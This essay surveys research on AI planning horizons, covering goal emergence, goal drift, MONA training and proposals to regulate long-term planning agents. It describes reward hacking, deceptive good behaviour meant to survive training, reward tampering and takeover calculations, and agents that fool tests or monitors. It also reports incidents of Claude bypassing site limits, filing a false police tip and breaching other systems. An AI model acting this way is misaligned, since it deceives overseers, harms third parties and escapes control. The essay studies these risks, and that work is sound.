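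The critics also explain the origin of an AI's wants differently. Training rewards an AI for doing well on each task by that task's own standard, so they think an AI that succeeds in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. They expect this tendency to grow with competence of every kind, not just competence at long tasks.

An AI might even complete a long project without looking past the next hour. A reviewer could score each hour of a six-month project by how much it seemed to help, and the AI could do good work throughout while wanting only a good score for the current hour. Companies work a little like this when employees carry out a ten-year strategy by trying to please their managers this quarter. (Somebody at the top usually does care about the ten years, though, and in Ana's company it is Ana.)

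Soares's defenders reply that an AI's wants are still wants even if people can control them. They would agree that long tasks and wanting go together before asking whether people will be able to see and control what very capable AI wants. The answer could depend largely on whether such an AI still writes its real reasons in its reasoning trace.

That reply preserves the claim but weakens it considerably, since Ana would like to hire an agent that pursues the permit stubbornly and drops it when told to. A later review of Soares's post also concludes that nothing in it proves disaster. An AI could want to finish a long project but want even more to act with integrity, as many people do. The argument makes persistence likely in any AI that handles long projects, but how developers train the AI determines whether its aim comes from the prompt or from its training.

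### What short training should teach

Barak and Edelman define a goal much as Soares does. An agent has a goal if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of what it did is that it was pursuing that goal. But they expect powerful AI to have short-term goals, because they expect developers to train it on short tasks.

One reason is that reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a long task, and each step may lead to a dead end, it rarely reaches a reward it can learn from. With a one-in-ten chance of a dead end at each step, it completes 10 steps about 35 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move, which an AI acting in the real world usually can't do.

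An AI might pick up longer goals on the job, after training, but Barak and Edelman think it would learn comparatively little there. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training data would take half a million years to read. (The essay says five million, which seems to be a slip.)

They then argue that a distant goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it correlates with what the training rewards. Suppose a language model trained to predict the next token of human text had the goal of maximizing its total score over a long passage of its own writing. It could write "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly because they would be hard to predict, but after ten or so, each "blah" would be nearly certain and score almost perfectly. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored one token at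 a time and never rewarded it for making later tokens easier to predict.

The essay applies the same reasoning to an AI programmer that writes both code and the tests for its future code. The AI could write a faulty test now, accept a low score, then pass easily for months. Barak and Edelman call this worry unfounded if training rewarded each task separately, because the AI never gained by giving up reward on one task to earn more on the next.

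### How distant goals could emerge anyway

Developers may accidentally extend an AI's goals further into the future when they correct its mistakes. Suppose they reward an AI for code that appears to work. It may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to delete error logs or fake reports from satisfied users. Weeks later, the developers discover some of the fakes and train the AI not to produce them. The AI could become honest, or it could learn to consider whether anyone will find out within weeks, rather than just within the next day. If the developers later correct frauds that took months to surface, they extend the period it considers even further.

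The same thing can happen through selection. Suppose 95 AIs cheat whenever they expect to get through the week unnoticed, and five with distant goals cheat only when they expect never to be caught. If each round of corrections removes half of the first group, fewer than three remain after five rounds, outnumbered by the five with distant goals. Developers mostly adjust one model rather than choose among a hundred, and honest AIs would also survive the corrections, so the example illustrates only the direction of the selection pressure.

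This scenario requires developers to keep penalizing visible misbehavior rather than fix its cause. An AI that fakes its results harms the company using it, as a dishonest accountant would, so the company has good reason to look for the cause. But training away the visible cases is tempting because it is easy and appears to work.

A distant goal could also survive training because it makes an AI behave well. Suppose an AI understands that it is in training and happens to want as many batteries as possible to exist in 2060. If it performs badly, training will change its goals, and it will then do less to increase the number of batteries. It therefore does its best on every short task. Almost any other distant goal would give it the same reason to perform well. Short-term rewards would then fail to remove the goal and could even reinforce it. This satisfies Barak and Edelman's condition, because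 the distant goal is correlated with doing well in training, although nobody intended it to be.

There are reasons to doubt that training would often produce far-reaching goals. Thinking about a goal for 2060 takes effort that an AI could avoid by aiming directly at its task. Training might also remove the goal before the AI became capable enough to protect it. And the large number of possible distant goals is only weak evidence that training will find one.

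This process would have to happen in nearly every capable system to deprive people of powerful AI with short-term goals by itself. That seems unlikely. But even occasional cases would be a problem if developers couldn't tell them from the rest, since both kinds of AI would do equally well in training.

Developers might also teach an AI a distant goal with no deception involved. If they reward it each day for whatever seems best for the company's profits in ten years, and they judge this well, the AI may score highest by caring about profits in ten years. But no training process can directly reward an AI for caring about the year five trillion, because nothing that happens then can affect a score today.

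### After developers began training on long tasks

Barak and Edelman's premise that training would be short-term holds less well than it did. Since about 2025, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning that scores the result of a long series of steps, for example by running the finished program.

The difficulty of finding any reward in a long task proved manageable, partly because language models don't start from random behaviour. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model trained only on human text might prove a difficult theorem once in a thousand attempts. That gives reinforcement learning something to reward, and training on checkable answers might raise the success rate to 30 per cent.

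Longer tasks also change the example of the AI programmer. If one training task includes writing tests and then writing the code they check, a faulty test can benefit the AI before the task ends. Training can then reward the sacrifice that Barak and Edelman thought it wouldn't. This extends the AI's concern to the end of the task, which could be hours or days away, but doesn't directly extend it by decades.

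In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what goals a model develops during such training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In a separate example, they asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grading program rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

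Models are sometimes suspicious of what a prompt tells them, so for the main experiment the researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training. They made two copies of each version of o3. One copy read invented articles and papers according to which the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the other. The second copy read the reverse. They then measured

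grader gap = how often the first copy uses the grader's favoured style − how often the second copy uses that same style

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader and followed its developers would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow over the training run, whether the researchers set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When they set those three against one another instead, the gaps stayed near zero. In another test, the researchers had the model promise not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it couldn't finish without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

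These results support the critics' account, in which training on many tasks makes an AI want whatever earns reward. But an AI might seek a grader's approval either for its own sake or to keep training from removing some other goal, as the AI that cares about 2060 would. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between these two motives.

The difference matters because an AI that wants only a good score on today's task has no reason to care what happens next year. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI that cares only about the return on a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than one that cares about a whole task, though both would be equally useful in typical cases.

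An AI might still come to care about things beyond its task fairly easily. If it thinks of itself as every running copy of the model, "my reward" includes the rewards of copies working on other tasks. Some kinds of training would discourage this. For example, if several copies work on the same software and each is scored only on its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help another loses points.

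### Why people find long-range scheming strange

The motivational claim is that AI values intermediate steps only as means, while people come to value them for their own sake. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) offers an explanation of why people do this, which makes the claim more precise.

Byrnes proposes that the brain has an *approval reward*, which makes people feel good when someone they like is pleased with them and bad when that person is displeased. The reward also works when they are alone, because they can imagine what their friends or heroes would think. Byrnes thinks this happens perhaps thousands of times a day and accounts for much of people's pride, shame and respect for rules.

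Suppose an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. Byrnes argues that something must make the class rewarding now, almost always the approval, real or imagined, for being on the way to becoming a doctor. Someone saving up for a car may likewise enjoy telling friends how the savings are growing. Byrnes argues that the student's brain can't be relying on a discount factor so close to 1 that a reward 15 years away still counts, because the student has never been a doctor and so has no past reward of that kind to learn from.

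On this account, people can follow very long plans because they get approval at every step. A plan whose first steps win no approval is unusual enough to arouse suspicion. Byrnes gives the example of people who take highly paid jobs to give the money to charity. Outsiders often assume they really want the money and status, and Byrnes thinks the practice became more common partly because a community that admires it formed. In fiction, characters with ingenious long-range schemes are mostly villains.

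Approval reward would also explain why Ana can happily give up batteries for teaching at forty. If the people she admires respect people who grow and change, the reward doesn't push her to protect her old goal. An AI without approval reward would have the usual instrumental reason to keep its goals.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Byrnes relies on everyday examples and a hypothesised circuit in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Some people spend years on schemes they would be ashamed to reveal, such as embezzlement. The theory can allow for such people if they are rare or have an unusually weak approval reward, but that flexibility makes it harder to test.

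### Would AI inherit the need for approval?

Byrnes expects an AI built mainly on reinforcement learning to have no approval reward unless its developers add one, which nobody knows how to do yet. Reward functions normally respond to what an AI does, while approval reward responds to what a person is thinking. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them, which is very different from taking pride in following them. AI also doesn't grow up in a human body among other people, and competing companies may not want to spend effort on developing an approval reward.

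Byrnes expects an AI without approval reward to choose its actions mainly for their effect on the future. It would treat as normal a plan that looks bad to everyone until the last step. Byrnes expects AI to differ most from people in what makes a plan attractive, and this difference doesn't require the AI to work out more steps.

Language models may be an exception, because they learn from human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for about 99 per cent of what makes their behaviour competent. A model trained to predict text turns what it reads directly into what it writes, whereas a person who reads about someone queuing for ice cream doesn't automatically join the queue. When people in human writing are kind, it usually isn't the first step of a plot, so a model that imitates them will usually stay kind too.

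Later training could weaken this inheritance. When people rate a model's answers, they favour kind behaviour, but they can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises. Training on results favours whatever works, and Byrnes expects it to make models more inclined to scheme, citing reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. This is an informed guess about proportions nobody has measured, though the growing grader gap in o3 is a change in the direction Byrnes feared.

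Byrnes doesn't expect language models to lead to AI as generally capable as people, and so declines to say who is right about them. So far, though, language models have done the longest projects described in detail, including the Fermat proof. The more pressing question is therefore whether their human habits survive heavy training on results, and developers can study that now.

### Refusing a step without sharing the goal

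Even an AI with rather inhuman motives might be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that current methods will give AI a messy mix of strange drives, that what such an AI most wants will be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to get what it most wants.

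Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that is free to reshape the world in pursuit of long-term goals. If those goals are even slightly wrong and the AI pursues them hard enough, the result may contain almost nothing that people value. But Carlsmith thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, rather than one they could trust with that much freedom. The motives that matter most for this are the AI's reasons to reject dangerous actions.

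Ana's agent could spend five years getting a factory built without sharing her hopes for the company. It would need to refuse certain steps, such as bribing the planning officer, even when they would help. Its reasons could be quite alien, as long as they led it to refuse whenever it actually had the chance. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, many of which are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

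This reduces the need to get an AI's values exactly right, but Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI may find the nearest strategy that its scruples don't rule out. For example, an agent that refuses to pay bribes but badly wants the permit may hire a consultant who pays them. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what the AI will do in a new situation, and there may be no second chance after the first one that really matters.

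Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, takes some comfort from how current models misbehave. When they deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to be trying to finish the task, to be helpful or harmless, or perhaps to survive. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal. Still, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on motives like those of current models in AI that is smarter than people, and hopes this will be necessary only until AI can help find something better.

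### Do errors get less consistent as models think for longer?

An AI with a far-reaching goal could do much more with it if it pursued the goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being, as they put it, a hot mess. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores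 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Longer reasoning could be less consistent simply because hard questions take longer and may also produce more scattered mistakes. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still much less consistent, though about equally accurate. That weakens the explanation but doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a confused model may both reason for longer and reach a random answer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the main experiment doesn't settle the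 conclusion.

Making models larger had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a toy problem where models learnt to move step by step towards a target, larger models reduced bias faster than variance. They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learnt to get there reliably.

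RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is a poor measure of danger. A model that is almost never wrong could have an error-incoherence close to 1 if its few errors were random, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the "Hot Mess" paper overstates the evidence on model size, since coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the comparisons.

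One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for how consistent a model's errors are across separate attempts. The study did not measure whether they are consistent *within* one attempt. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of superintelligent AI better than thought experiments do.

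This debate has few measurements, and the study's mostly concern something other than long-range goals. Ten copies of an AI could each pursue a different goal faithfully for a year, yet look incoherent when compared with one another. The tasks also had clear right answers, so they gave the models little opportunity to show a hidden goal. The study does suggest that long chains of reasoning are prone to random failure unless something corrects them. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

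### Can an agent keep the goal it was given?

Researchers who study *goal drift* follow an agent through a single run and record whether it strays from its assigned goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can replace the assigned one. An agent may keep searching for information it already has, or an agent assigned to check answers may reject good ones.

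*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two causes of drift over hundreds or thousands of steps. In the first, the goal is still in the text the model is reading, but the model loses track of which object the goal refers to. In the second, the goal has dropped out of the text. An agent that loses its goal in the second way was keeping it in its notes, whereas Ana would remember that she wanted a factory even if she lost her business plan. This fits the critics' view that the wants of current agents come largely from their prompts.

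Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated fund with the goal of maximizing profit, while messages and news pressed them to cut emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) / total money

Drift is 0.2 when 80 per cent of the money goes towards the goal and 20 per cent goes against it. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models' drift stayed at almost exactly zero.

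The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. In another experiment, they gave a model the profit goal for 15 steps and then, without announcing it, changed the goal in its instructions to cutting emissions.

| Model | After taking over from the drifting model | After its own goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal |
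| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Switched to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Mostly switched to the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal when its instructions changed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran each trading experiment only ten times. In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, inheriting another model's record had a different effect, so the ranking may not carry over to other kinds of work.

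Another experiment relates more closely to the worry about means becoming ends. The agent had to cut emissions first, as an instrumental goal, then switch to profit once it passed a set threshold. Newer models generally identified when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones, though their instructions required them to use the whole budget.

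A person might do this out of attachment to the old investments, but a language model may simply be continuing the pattern in the preceding text. Earlier work with the same simulation found that this was the main cause of drift, and a long record of buying environmental stocks is a strong pattern. The instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini drifted when they didn't state explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

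Agents that resisted drift better would be more useful for long projects, but Menon and colleagues point out that they could also keep up a deception for longer, which is currently limited by agents' difficulty in sticking to a goal. Such agents might also be harder to correct. The models that kept buying profitable stocks after their instructions had changed were pursuing a stable goal, but no longer the assigned one.

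## What does the planning horizon mean for testing, regulating and controlling AI?

Some researchers want governments to prohibit AI agents similar to one that keeps to a single goal for years, even after its instructions have changed. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They define a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon.

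An agent can meet the definition without planning every step to the end of its horizon. For example, an agent that rewrote its plan every morning would qualify if it judged each new version by the distant result. The definition also covers fairly weak systems, so the proposed ban applies only to those capable enough to escape human control.

### Why such an agent might remove people

The paper's main example is an agent that learns to maximize its reward, which people may withhold. Suppose Ana lets such an agent run her company and rewards it by typing a score into a computer each week. If the agent understands its situation, it can see that its reward depends on the number in the computer, whatever happens to the batteries. It could get more reward by taking over the computer and keeping Ana away from it. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen adds that the agent would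 never be finished, because it could always use more resources to make interference a little less likely.

The planning horizon matters because an agent that tries to take control gives up a lot of reward at first. Say the agent normally earns 1 point a week. If it tries to take control, it earns nothing for 50 weeks, then has a 70 per cent chance of earning 2 points a week from then on, and otherwise gets nothing. Over one year, the attempt yields an average of about 3 points, compared with 52 from ordinary work. Over ten years, the attempt yields an average of 658 points, compared with 520 from ordinary work. The attempt becomes worthwhile once the agent's planning horizon passes 175 weeks.

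The odds matter just as much. In this example, an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success is never worthwhile, however far ahead the agent looks. This is Carlsmith's point about the paperclip again, and it means a long horizon gives an agent a motive only when control is fairly easy to take.

Cohen also lists several assumptions behind the argument, including that the agent is at least as good as people at working out how the world might operate, and that it can experiment with its own inputs without giving up much. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent would treat tampering with its reward as a possible form of success. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and Cohen says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. An AI might be similarly reluctant to tamper with its reward.

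In 2024, Cohen thought language models were weak reward-seekers that got their strength from imitating human text. That is less reassuring now that developers train them heavily on results, and o3's growing grader gap is roughly what one would expect from Cohen's argument. But an AI that optimizes for its score on today's task has no reason to give up 50 weeks of reward.

### Why tests might miss it

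Cohen and colleagues think that tests would probably not reveal the danger of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. Testers can't safely offer it a real chance to take control, because it might succeed. They can offer a fake chance, but an agent that recognises the fake has good reason to behave well until its release. Cohen points out that such tests could work for years, with hundreds of papers supporting them, and then fail on the first agent that recognises the fake.

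Besides trying to fool a finished agent, researchers can examine its internal activity, or compare versions saved during training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. An early version may show a tendency that it can't yet hide. These methods can find evidence of a problem, but nobody has shown that they can rule one out.

A regulator would also struggle to infer an agent's planning horizon from its behaviour. Suppose Ana offers her agent a choice between 100 now and 200 in five years. If it takes the 200, it may care about year five, but it may also be following her instruction to think long term, or trying to please a reviewer who likes patience. If it takes the 100, it may be short-sighted, or doubt that she will pay, or want to look short-sighted. METR's task time horizon doesn't help, since it measures tasks by how long they take people.

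Developers' records are probably a better source, because they show what the training rewarded and over what period. They also suit the definition, which emphasizes what an algorithm is *designed* to do. But the definition would miss an agent that picked up a distant goal by accident, which is one of the cases people worry about most.

### What a ban would cover

The proposal would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen describes how this might work. Legislators would write the definition into law. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce them. The rules would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since Cohen expects them to act no more capably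 than the people they imitate. Governments could relax the rules once someone worked out how to build long-term planning agents safely.

Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems and thinks some long-term planning agents could be magnificent. Nobody can yet tell which ones. The number of harmless systems stopped would depend partly on what counts as "long", which the definition doesn't specify. Developers already train agents on tasks that last hours or days. A threshold of a week could ban a capable agent that writes software for Ana's batteries, while a threshold of a decade would let developers train agents on five-year goals.

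Banning AI that plans over long horizons would sacrifice less useful work if Barak and Edelman are right that people assisted by short-term AI can do most of the same work. The ban would also prevent less harm if an agent can become dangerous without a long horizon, by gaining one useful position after another.

### What the law measures

Existing laws mostly use the amount of computing that went into training. As Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

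training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. But the threshold doesn't distinguish between a program that only predicts text and an agent trained to maximize profit over ten years if both took the same amount of computing to train.

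The Act does include autonomy among the factors the European Commission can consider when deciding whether to treat a model below the threshold like one above it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for serious risks. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, also define the models they cover by training compute. None of these laws makes the planning horizon a legal test. California counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, however far ahead the model was planning.

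Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what an agent can do. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, points out that agents now get much of their reasoning ability from the compute they use while running. They can also store the results of one long search and reuse them in the next, so a regulator can't easily tell where one run ends and another begins.

### Counting actions instead

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row before a person steps in. The simplest version would let agents take T consecutive actions once there was good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carried very little risk. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, what that limit is, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, leaving out private steps such as writing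 a line of reasoning.

This has an advantage over the ban, because anyone with the agent's records can count its actions without knowing its goals. The evidence is harder to get, because the possible sequences of actions multiply so quickly that testers can try only a sample. If they run a million and see no disaster, they can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 3 in a million per run. That would still allow for about 300 disasters in 100 million runs of ordinary use.

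The rule also assumes that action 101 will be much like the first hundred. An agent waiting for an opportunity would break this assumption, because its good behaviour so far would be part of its plan.

The number of actions an agent takes also doesn't reveal how far ahead it plans. A single bank transfer could be the last step of a five-year scheme. Osogami accepts that the length of an action sequence is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that longer sequences let an agent bring about more outcomes, including more dangerous ones. An agent with a five-year plan could stop for Ana's approval every hundred actions and then continue the same plan. These regular checks would help only if there was something for her to notice.

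### Small gains and long waits

An agent that gathers advantages step by step leaves a pattern that people can notice. Ana's purchasing agent might ask for a higher spending limit, then for access to the payroll, then for authority to sign contracts. Each request may be sensible, but she can look at them together. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious, 100 steps have an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once. An agent that waits and then takes one decisive step has only a 2 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious.

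But an agent waiting for an opportunity usually has to act in the meantime. It needs the means to use the opportunity, which is why even Yampolskiy's patient AI gathers resources and trust for decades. It also has to keep checking whether the opportunity has come, and revise its plan when Ana changes banks or moves the factory. A plan left unchanged for ten years would probably fail for the same reasons as any other fixed plan. And a language model usually has to keep a long plan in its notes, which people can read, and find a way to preserve the plan when Ana replaces the model with a newer one.

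This activity might look like ordinary work, since a purchasing agent is supposed to study suppliers and build trust with them. If that lowers the chance of suspicion from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent per step, the chance that anyone becomes suspicious over 100 steps is only about 2 per cent. The hardest case is when people do the preparation themselves. If the agent is good at its job, Ana may keep giving it more authority, and it would only have to go on being useful. Its behaviour would then give no warning, although Ana could still check the list of what it can now do.

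A long plan does leave a trail, but the trail is easy to misread, and a short trail doesn't prove that the planning horizon is short. If developers respond to warnings by training an agent until its monitor stops raising alarms, they may only teach it to avoid the monitor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive.

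### Rewarding steps that people approve

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest changing what training rewards. A developer could reward Ana's agent when the council grants the permit, however the agent got it. This feedback on *outcomes* lets an agent discover methods that nobody thought of, including bad ones. The developer could instead have a reviewer score each step, such as choosing a site or writing to the council.

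Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so scoring the steps isn't enough. In one of the DeepMind experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for code that passed them. Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the code scores 1.0 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. The total is 1.9 with simple tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so ordinary training teaches the model to write simple tests, even though no reviewer preferred them.

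MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit:

ordinary training: reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA: reward now + approval

Here γ is the discount factor, which MONA in effect sets to zero. In the example, both kinds of test now earn 0.9, so the model has no incentive to make them simple. The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. The agent can therefore still learn to do things that will help in a year, provided the overseer can see why they would.

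The researchers tried this in three settings:

- In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash models with ordinary training earned more reward than models trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.
- In a loan task, a model summarised invented applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from its own summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer and cash flow a 70 per cent guide. With ordinary training, nationality still affected the decisions, although the summaries didn't mention it. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made almost no difference.
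- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough horizon, it learnt to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one block, as intended.

In the grid world, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training counted. When the overseer's approval was accurate, one step was enough. When it was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but too long a horizon brought back the cheating. Jiang and colleagues also found that an intermediate horizon worked best in their toy worlds, because their agents had too little data. More data wouldn't have helped in the grid world, since the fault was in what the reward measured.

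The approval has to be a real forecast. When the researchers instead based it on what happened after a second, unchanging model finished the loan task, the decisions again depended on nationality.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always earn less of the reward that developers measure. When that reward is accurate, the agent is also worse at its task. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve the move beforehand, so MONA would probably never have taught it. In Barak and Edelman's terms, the method turns an AI chief executive into something more like an adviser, because every step has to make sense to the board. MONA would sacrifice the most performance if advanced AI's main advantage lies in strategies that people can't follow. Farquhar and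 colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can still find and fix most cheating in them.

There are also dangers that MONA doesn't address. A model can cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers. It still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. If one step is big enough to do serious harm, approving the previous step won't help, so developers have to keep steps small. And MONA restricts what training rewards, without limiting how far ahead the agent can look. It should make developers less likely to lengthen an AI's horizon by accident, but a distant goal could survive if it makes the AI behave well at every step.

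The experiments are also much simpler than running a company. The two with language models had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but very weak evidence of how much would be lost by using it in a project that takes months.

Cohen has proposed a related design, in which an agent pursues only the reward available within one session, and the session ends before its actions can affect the outside world. Such an agent might accurately predict what would happen afterwards but have no incentive to influence it. The design would be awkward for tasks that need quick contact with customers or markets, which rules out most of what Ana wants.

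### Long plans or local shortcuts?

Failures that developers have reported give some idea of which danger is closer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

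Most of this behavior looks limited to the task at hand. A model with a long-range plan would tend to keep what it gained and use it in later tasks, whereas one that planned only to get past an obstacle would have no further use for it once the task was over. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It is hard to see what long-range plan the tip could have served.

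More serious incidents came to light in the summer, when Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the preliminary explanation that the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing it was a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm for the narrow goal of solving the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records found no further cases as bad as the four already known.

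This is a company's account of its own models, and the search looked for signs of internet access, not long-range plans. It would have missed a plan that had so far consisted of good behaviour. There is also some contrary evidence from simulated workplaces, where Anthropic found models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. That is more than a shortcut, though it needn't involve looking years ahead.

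A long sequence of harmful actions does not prove that a model has a long planning horizon, because a local goal can also lead to one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at whatever task it had. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations.

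A ban on long-term planning agents might not have applied to any of these models, if their goals ended with the task. A limit on consecutive actions would apply to them however far ahead they planned, and MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. Neither would have done much to prevent the false tip, because submitting a form is a single action.

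## What does the planning horizon mean for forecasting?

A government deciding whether to ban long-term planning agents needs to know what such an agent would do and how soon anyone could build one. These are separate forecasts, and both depend on how AI systems plan.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and he would guess the same move for both in any given position. But he still expects Kasparov to win. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player means predicting how the game will end.

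The essay's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, drives well enough and knows the roads.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader objects that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. But a blocked ball stops, whereas the friend tries another road. Another reader compares the friend to a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather.

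Forecasts of this kind therefore don't require full-horizon planning. The visitor can be confident about the outcome because the friend keeps the same goal and changes the route when necessary. A driver who followed a fixed list of turns would miss the flight if a road were closed.

### When nobody knows the destination

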